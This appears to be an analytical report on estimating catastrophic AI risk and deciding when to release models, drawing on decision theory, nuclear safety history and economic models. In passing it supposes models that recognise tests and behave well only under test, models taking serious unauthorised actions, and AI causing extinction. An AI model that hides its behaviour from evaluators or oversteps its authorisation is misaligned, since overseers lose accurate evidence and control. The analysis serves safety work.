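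Suppose a risk model puts a catastrophe at one in a million. There is a 1 per cent chance that the model is unsound, and in that case the probability is one in a thousand. The total is

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about eleven in a million. More than 90 per cent of this comes from the possibility that the model is unsound, so refining its parameters would hardly change the total. The worst-case limit for safety cases comes from the same formula, with a catastrophe assumed to be certain if the argument fails.

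A 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

- The underlying theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating.
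- A sound theory can lead to a bad model. In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.
- Someone can make a mistake in the calculation. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their main example concerns particle colliders. Before a collider opened at Brookhaven in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw.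 The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Correcting the flaw gave them a lower limit of one in a trillion.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for estimates in the middle of the range, an error could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Suppose a model's estimate is 5 per cent, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the model is unsound and the risk is really 1 per cent. The overall estimate then falls to 4.2 per cent. But when a model's estimate is one in a million, the true risk can be lower by at most one in a million, while it could be higher by far more than that.

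The formula's weak point is P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails. If it were 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the worked example would rise from eleven in a million to about 100 in a million. If it were 1 in 100,000, the total would be about one in a million, almost the same as the model's own estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use. The formula can still show that a tiny estimate deserves less trust than it seems to, but it doesn't provide a reliable replacement.

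A second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a 1 per cent chance of being unsound, both fail in only 1 in 10,000 cases, and the total in the worked example falls to about 1.1 in a million. Physicists used this approach for the Large Hadron Collider, arguing that any black holes it made would evaporate, that any that did not would probably keep an electric charge and be stopped harmlessly, and that the survival of dense stars ruled out the remaining dangerous cases. An AI developer might likewise argue that its model cannot help an attacker much and that its safeguards would stop an attacker anyway. But the two arguments could fail together if both rely on tests that the model recognised as tests.

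### Pathways missing from the total

Analysts can also reserve some probability inside the model for routes they have not thought of. In a Bayesian network they do this with a leak term, ℓ:

P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − ℓ) × (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₘ)

The gang that could get into a company by phishing (20 per cent) or through a software flaw (10 per cent) had a 28 per cent chance of getting in. Adding a leak of 5 per cent for all other routes raises this to 31.6 per cent. Analysts can also add a leak to the steps an attacker must complete, to represent the chance that an attack succeeds without one they thought essential.

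SaferAI's first models leave out the leak term for simplicity, although Murray and colleagues acknowledge its importance. The omission may matter little for common crimes, and analysts could estimate the leak from past cases. If 5 of 50 investigated break-ins used a route missing from the analysts' list, that would give the analysts some basis for an estimate. Rare catastrophes provide no such record, and the leak can make up most of the risk. If the known pathways add up to 1 in 100,000 and analysts guess that the leak is 1 in 10,000, the total is about eleven times the figure for the known pathways, and nearly all of it is a guess.

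A model without a leak tends to give a lower bound, because adding a pathway can only increase the probability that at least one leads to harm. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants thought many current methods work this way. If the nine scenarios in SaferAI's cybercrime study accounted for 40 per cent of all losses, for example, the true total loss would be two and a half times their combined losses.

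The sum is a lower bound only if the analysts have not overestimated the pathways they included. Some of SaferAI's nine estimates may be too high, because they leave out safeguards and defenders' responses.

A model that omits some pathways to harm gives a lower bound on the risk. If that bound is above a developer's limit, it can justify stopping a release, because the missing pathways can only add to the risk. A bound below the limit cannot justify approving a release, because the missing pathways might take the risk above the limit. Jackson and colleagues therefore consider lower bounds adequate for choosing which safeguards to work on first, and recommend conservative upper bounds for enforcing a limit.

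### Heavy tails and invented disasters

Even a complete list of pathways can give a total that is far too low if a few enormous losses make up much of the average. Suppose every AI incident causes at least $1 million of damage, and the chance that one causes at least x is

P(damage ≥ x) = (x / $1 million)^(−1.1)

The median incident costs about $1.9 million, but the mean is $11 million. The costliest 1 per cent of incidents account for about two-thirds of all losses on average. A record of 50 incidents has a 60 per cent chance of including none of these, and an analyst who averaged such a record would probably greatly underestimate the mean. If the exponent were −1 instead of −1.1, the mean would be infinite, and any estimate would depend on the largest loss the analyst thought possible.

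*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes that people deliberately invent the disasters missing from their risk models. It starts from what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. The proposal is modelled on a programme in which the US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary terrorist attacks. One request described a car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, with 100 pounds of TNT, a stated quantity of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west.

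For AI, one group would write similarly detailed scenarios. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent from easily available ingredients, then spreads it through New York subway cars one winter morning. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often each scenario might happen and what it would cost. An agency would add the results to its estimate of total risk, publish them and commission another scenario.

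The paper sorts disasters into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined. If an imagined disaster would happen λ times a year and cost ξ each time, an analyst who does not speculate systematically, and has only a probability π of thinking of it, will on average underestimate annual losses by

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

A $50 billion disaster expected once in 1,000 years adds $50 million a year to expected losses. If an analyst has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of it, the analyst's estimate will be too low by an average of $40 million a year.

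Separating the two jobs should also guard against exaggeration. Writers who have spent weeks on a frightening story may come to find it likely, whereas underwriters who had no part in it can give it a very low probability. Detail helps the underwriters estimate the damage, but it also makes the exact story less probable. They would have to estimate how often something of that kind might happen, since a bomb at one street corner is only a tiny part of the risk from car bombs.

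The mathematical argument for the proposal assumes that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average to zero. If the underwriters all underestimated unfamiliar disasters, writing more scenarios would not remove the bias. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that people who speculate regularly may become overconfident and forget the disasters that nobody has imagined. They think trying the exercise is the best way to find out whether it is worthwhile.

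### The Reactor Safety Study

The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, according to Jackson and colleagues. Engineers can now compare its estimates with decades of experience. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied two plants in detail and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. For 100 reactors, the team estimated the chance of an accident killing at least 1,000 people at about one in a million per year, roughly the same as its estimate for a meteorite. In its charts, the team gave the probabilities of nuclear accidents an uncertainty of about a factor of five in either direction.

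After criticism of the study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In its 1978 report, the group supported the method but found that the study had too little data and treated uncertainty inconsistently. The group could not tell whether the estimate for core melts was too high or too low, but it was "certain that the error bands are understated". It also noted that no set of fault trees and event trees can be mathematically complete. In January 1979 the commission said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable.

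Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor's core melted. American power reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years. At a rate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one happening by then was about 2 per cent, or about 11 per cent at the pessimistic end of a factor-of-five range. But the accident also improved the study's reputation, because Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than a large pipe break, which had been the regulators' main concern.

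A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in 1986, and three cores melted at Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The world's power reactors had by then run for about 14,000 reactor-years. At the study's rate, the expected number of core-melt accidents in that time was 0.7. There were three, counting Fukushima as one, and the chance of at least three at that rate was about 3 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the study covered only American designs and the Chernobyl reactor was very different. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two accidents, and the chance of at least two was about 16 per cent. The record suggests, but does not prove, that the study's estimate was too low, perhaps by a factor of four.

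Fukushima also involved a pathway that the study had given little weight. Rasmussen's team had concluded that floods, earthquakes and other outside events added little to the risk, and had analysed one reactor at a time. At Fukushima, a tsunami higher than the plant's defences flooded the emergency power equipment of several reactors at once.

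## Deciding when both deployment and delay have costs

A developer has to decide whether to release its AI model even if its risk estimate may be several times too low, as the Reactor Safety Study's probably was. If it holds the model back, people lose whatever help the model would have given them.

Suppose releasing a model brings 1 unit of benefit, and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. Experts are 95 per cent confident that the release has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and 5 per cent confident that the chance is 1 per cent. Holding the model back yields 0. The table shows the average result of each choice at each level of risk.

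| | Risk is 0.01% (95% likely) | Risk is 1% (5% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1 − 10 = −9 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

### Rules for choosing

The expected-value rule multiplies each result by its probability and adds the products. Releasing the model is worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × (−9) = 0.405, so under this rule the developer should release it. The main argument for the rule is that following it through many separate decisions usually gives the best total. The main objection is that the answer depends on the 5 per cent, which nobody can check. If the experts gave the higher risk a probability of 10 per cent, the expected value would be −0.09. A large enough catastrophe would also leave nobody to make the later decisions that were supposed to balance the loss.

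Many people also treat a known risk differently from an unknown one. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black were less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely than red. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Ellsberg reported that some experts on decision theory kept these preferences even after he pointed out the conflict.

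Defenders of expected value reply that Ellsberg showed how people choose, not how they should choose. Suppose one drug kills 1 per cent of patients, and another is equally likely to kill none of them or 1.8 per cent. A regulator who approves only the first drug avoids the unknown risk but should expect more deaths.

Under maximin, the developer compares only the worst result of each option, −9 for releasing the model and 0 for holding it back, so it should hold the model back. The philosopher John Rawls thought this rule reasonable when people have little basis for the probabilities, care little about gains above what they can be sure of, and could suffer an intolerable loss. The economist John Harsanyi objected that it would forbid someone in New York from flying to a much better job in Chicago, because the plane might crash.

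In the example, maximin would hold the model back even if the higher risk had a probability of one in a million, or if the benefit were 9 units instead of 1. Critics therefore say that it ignores losses from waiting, but it does count them if they could be large enough. If the model were needed to stop attacks on hospitals, and holding it back could lead to a loss of 12 units, maximin would favour release.

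Minimax regret accounts for missed benefits. An option's regret is the difference between its result and the best result available at the same level of risk. Releasing the model has a regret of 9 if the risk is high, while holding it back has a regret of 0.9 if the risk is low. The rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, which here is holding the model back.

A weakness of this rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which option it selects. Suppose the developer could also release the model without any safeguards, with a result of 20 if the risk is low and −100 if it is high. The maximum regret is then 20 for holding the model back, 19.1 for the ordinary release and 100 for the release without safeguards, so the rule now selects the ordinary release.

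The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between hope and caution:

score = α × best result + (1 − α) × worst result

The number α runs from 0 for complete pessimism, which gives maximin, to 1 for complete optimism. Releasing the model scores 9.9α − 9, which is above zero only if α is more than about 0.91. The rule lets people be cautious without considering only the worst case, but the evidence doesn't determine which α to use. The rule also ignores every result between the best and the worst.

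In robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND, analysts test a proposed policy under many combinations of assumptions instead of starting from one set of probabilities. They look for the conditions in which the policy fails and change it until it does acceptably well under most of the combinations. People who disagree about the probabilities may still agree on such a policy. However, the analysts have to decide which assumptions to include and what counts as acceptable, and sometimes every policy fails badly under some plausible assumption.

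In the example, releasing the model is better than holding it back as long as the probability of the higher risk is below 9.1 per cent. A board whose members' estimates of that probability ranged from 2 to 50 per cent could not agree on either option, so the analysts would look for a third option.

### What a test is worth

Suppose a test reveals the true risk but lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1 units. If the risk is low, the developer releases the model, for a net value of 0.8. Otherwise, the developer holds it back, for a net value of −0.1. If the probability of low risk is 0.95, the expected value is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × (−0.1) = 0.755.

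The value of information is the expected value of deciding after learning something, minus the expected value of deciding now. For a perfect test, that is 0.855 − 0.405 = 0.45 before subtracting any losses from the test itself, so the developer should run the test if those losses are less than 0.45.

| Rule | Choice without a test | Choice with a test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release | Test |
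| Maximin | Hold back | Hold back |
| Minimax regret | Hold back | Test |
| Hurwicz | Release if α is above 0.91 | Test if α is between 0.11 and 0.99 |

Testing is also the kind of policy that robust decision making is designed to find. It has the highest expected value whenever the probability of the higher risk is between about 1 and 89 per cent, so the divided board could agree on it. Under maximin, the developer would not test, because it might lose 0.1 by testing and then hold the model back anyway.

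Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test never flags a low-risk model but catches only some high-risk ones. Its value is then 0.45 multiplied by the share of high-risk models it catches, so it is worth its cost of 0.1 only if that share is more than 22 per cent. The share could fall below that if some high-risk models detect the test and behave well because of it.

Information is worth nothing if it cannot change the decision. With a benefit of 20 units, releasing the model would be worthwhile at either level of risk, so the developer would have no reason to pay for the test. A company that would release the model whatever the test showed would have no reason to pay for it either.

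### When the spread matters

If the developer must make a single decision now, expected value depends only on the mean probability of a catastrophe, which in the example is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595 per cent. The spread matters if the developer can use the test to learn the true risk in time to act on it, because the test would be useless if the risk were already known.

Uncertainty about the risk also matters when a release cannot be undone. Suppose the benefit and the risk are spread evenly over two years, and the developer will learn the true risk after the first year whether or not it has released the model. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit but lets the developer avoid the second year's risk if it proves high, and has an expected value of 0.4275. If the developer could withdraw the model, releasing it now would be worth 0.2025 in the first year and 0.4275 in the second,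 or 0.63 in total. If it could not, releasing now would be worth only 0.405, and it should wait. If the risk were known to be 0.0595 per cent, releasing now would still be worth 0.405 but waiting only 0.2025, so the developer should release the model immediately.

Writing about building on wild land in 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general argument that a reversible option has extra value when people expect to learn more. A comparison of average costs and benefits leaves this value out.

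A risk limit can also make the spread of a risk estimate matter. Jackson and colleagues want limits to be numerical even when they account for uncertainty, so that people can see when a model is approaching one. Suppose a regulator sets the limit at 0.1 per cent, the point at which the expected loss equals the benefit. The model passes if the regulator compares the mean risk with the limit. If there is a 5 per cent chance that the risk is ten times the limit, the model fails when the developer must be 99 per cent confident that the risk is below the limit, but passes when 90 per cent confidence is enough. A developer with a probability interval instead of a distribution must similarly choose which end to compare with the limit.

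### Growth against extinction

The example simply assumes that a catastrophe is 1,000 times as bad as the release is good. The economist Charles Jones tried to work out how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. In the simpler of two models, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by g a year and has a probability δ of killing everyone each year. Society should keep using it as long as

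δ × v < g

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v is about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

Jones sets g at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, and describes the risk figures as made up. With these values, society should use AI until v reaches 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so v rises slowly and society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If δ is 2 per cent,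 society should not start, whichever of these values γ takes, because v starts at 6 and 2 × 6 is more than 10.

In the second model, the risk of extinction arises only once, when society adopts AI. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

| Assumption | AI raises growth to 10% | AI makes consumption unlimited at once |
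|---|---|---|
| γ just above 1 | 35% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| γ = 2, and AI halves the death rate | 29% | 30% |

When γ is 2, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk because well-being has a ceiling. On a scale where life today is worth 6 and death is worth 0, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above 7. Longer lives justify far more risk because they add years of life, which is also what extinction would take away. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer, but raises it if AI also makes them live longer. With γ at 2 and almost no discounting, the acceptable risk is 3 per cent in the first case and 91 per cent in the second.

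Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, which many readers would reject. The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code in 2025, Houlden reported that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

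### Gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast an economy should adopt a technology while still learning whether it is dangerous. In the paper's numerical example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. The disaster would do damage worth one to five times the output of each sector using the technology, and half of those sectors would be unable to switch back.

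By Bayes's rule, the probability of a disaster falls from 20 per cent to 8.4 per cent after 20 years without one, and to 3.3 per cent after 40. Adoption should therefore begin in the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and spread to the others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

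Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from a technology grows with its abilities, so in their model a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth also makes the loss from a delay smaller relative to the long-run benefits. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

Their case for going slowly also depends on people learning about the danger over time, no matter how little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes instead that people discover harms only through use, and often reaches the opposite conclusion.

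Suppose AI brings 1 unit of benefit in each of two periods, and there is a 26 per cent chance that it also does 4 units of damage in each. The expected value of full adoption is 1 − 0.26 × 4 = −0.04 per period. But if full adoption in the first period is certain to reveal any harm, and society can then stop, it is worth −0.04 + 0.74 × 1 = 0.70 over both periods. If society can't stop, full adoption is worth −0.08. In that case, society should adopt AI in about half the economy, which has an even chance of revealing any harm and leaves the other half free to stay out.

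Gans's assumption fits harms such as misinformation, which may depend on how millions of people respond and which laboratory tests might miss. It does not fit an engineered epidemic well, because the first sign of harm could be the catastrophe itself.

### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares AI with surgery for a fatal disease, because everyone alive today will otherwise die of something else. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that AI far more capable than humans could keep them as healthy as 20-year-olds, with a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the probability that it kills everyone instead, launching it lengthens the average life when

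(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 per cent. The long lifespan drives this result. If AI extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the acceptable risk would fall to 33 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. If people can wait for AI to become safer, the acceptable risk is much lower. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, so about 2.5 per cent die during a year's delay, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the risk is 50 per cent, waiting a year raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent, a relative gain of 10 per cent, which is well worth the delay. If the risk is 5 per cent, the chance rises only from 95 to 95.5 per cent, so launching immediately is better. The safety gain and the deaths from delay roughly balance at a risk of 20 per cent.

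In most of Bostrom's cases, the best delay is at most a few years. Waiting is pointless if safety research is very slow, and need not be long if it is very fast. Bostrom expects research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when people can study it directly. He therefore often favours developing it quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full release.

Bostrom considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for another paper. Including them would strengthen the case for delay. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent, a year's delay is worth it for existing people if it lowers that risk by 2 percentage points. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and each counted as much as an existing life, a reduction of about 0.15 points would be enough. Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving the work to secret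 military programmes.

All these delays depend on how quickly research makes AI safer, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines how productive the research must be for a regulator to limit both the monthly risk and the total delay. The numbers come from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. On these estimates, AI developed at full speed would go from automating software engineering to surpassing top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The leading country could delay for a year before a rival caught up.

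Without any safety research, the final system's risk would be about 57 times the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. Even if a company devoted all its computing power to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and the total would be about 17 of the 30 months available. If research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy would allow both promises to be kept.

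One policy that works at 69 per cent is to spend the first year entirely on safety research. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can then follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent. Customers lose all of the first two years' service and 13 per cent of the value of five years' service. Gan assumes that the company obeys the rules, and represents the rival only as a deadline.

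### Staged release

A developer can also learn by releasing a model to a small group first, as OpenAI did with Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions. The pilot must be able to show warning signs milder than a catastrophe, because the developer would learn almost nothing from the absence of a catastrophe alone.

If the high-risk version of the model takes a serious unauthorised action in one conversation in 10,000, and the low-risk version in one in a million, a pilot of 50,000 conversations would be very informative.

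| Serious incidents in the pilot | Probability that the risk is high |
|---|---|
| Before the pilot | 5% |
| None | 0.04% |
| One | 3.6% |
| Two | 79% |

The developer should stop after two incidents, because release has a positive expected value only if the probability of the higher risk is below 9.1 per cent.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, gives three conditions for a step-by-step decision to preserve a choice. The company needs a credible right to stop, a limit on what it can lose in the meantime, and a real decision to make later. Releasing a model's weights for download fails the first condition, because the developer cannot get the copies back. A pilot of a model that could help start an epidemic may fail the second, because one participant could be enough to start one.

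Early use can also reveal little about deliberate misuse. Developers usually choose trustworthy people for a pilot. Even if they chose users at random, and one user in a million wanted to carry out an attack, a pilot with 10,000 users would have only a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. An attack that takes a year to prepare would not show up in a three-month pilot. A developer learns more about these dangers by paying experts to try to misuse the model.

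A regulator could require deployment in stages by limiting how far a company may expand its technology in each period. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a cap that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives, for a technology that no one can scale back. The company may know more than the regulator, but it gains more from success than society does or suffers less from harm. The paper proves that no other rule guarantees society a better result in the worst case. Because the company favors the technology more than society does, it has good reason for caution if it expands more slowly than the cap allows, and society benefits too. The proof assumes that the regulator can observe the technology's scale and enforce the cap.

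Competitors make waiting harder. Suppose the risk is known to be 1 per cent and gives each of two companies an expected loss of 10 units, whether one or both release a model. They would split a benefit of 1 unit if both released, and each would get 0 if neither did. A company that expects its rival to release gets −10 by holding back and −9.5 by releasing too, so it releases. Each would hold back if it were sure the other would, so both have a reason to seek an agreement they can check.

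*Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, studies two companies that choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the companies can keep racing indefinitely when the risk is low but not when it is high, and pacing is harder to sustain when they can hide what their models can do. If the companies mistake a high risk for a low one, they may race when they should not.

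### Ranking safeguards

A developer that decides to release a model also has to choose its safeguards. Jackson and colleagues note that descriptions of catastrophic scenarios are hard to use for this choice without numbers. Those numbers can be useful even if the total they produce is badly wrong.

Suppose a developer uses SaferAI's formula, which multiplies the number of attackers by three other factors, including the chance of success. A filter on the model's answers would cut that chance by 80 per cent, and monitoring users' accounts would halve it. Whether there are 10 attackers or 1,000, the filter leaves 20 per cent of the harm and monitoring leaves 50 per cent. An error in the number of attackers scales both results by the same factor, so it cannot change which measure prevents more harm.

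The ranking of the safeguards depends on how effective they are, which is also uncertain. Suppose the filter might cut an attack's chance of success by 60, 80 or 90 per cent, and monitoring by 30, 50 or 70 per cent, with all nine combinations equally likely. The filter is better in eight of them. An analyst can make the same comparison in a Monte Carlo simulation by using the same random draws for both safeguards and counting how often each is better. Drawing the number of attackers separately for each safeguard would make the ranking look much less certain than it is.

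The absolute risk matters again when the safeguards reduce the benefit of release by different amounts. In the release example, suppose the filter reduces the benefit by 0.3 units because it blocks many legitimate requests, and monitoring reduces it by 0.1. At the mean risk of 0.0595 per cent, releasing the model with monitoring is worth 0.60 and releasing it with the filter is worth 0.58. The filter is better if the risk is above 0.067 per cent, so a small error in the estimate could change which safeguard is the better choice.

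A ranking can also be wrong because the risk model omits a pathway to harm. If the risk model leaves out theft of the AI model's weights, better protection against theft would not reduce the estimated harm, so that protection would rank last however much harm it actually prevented.
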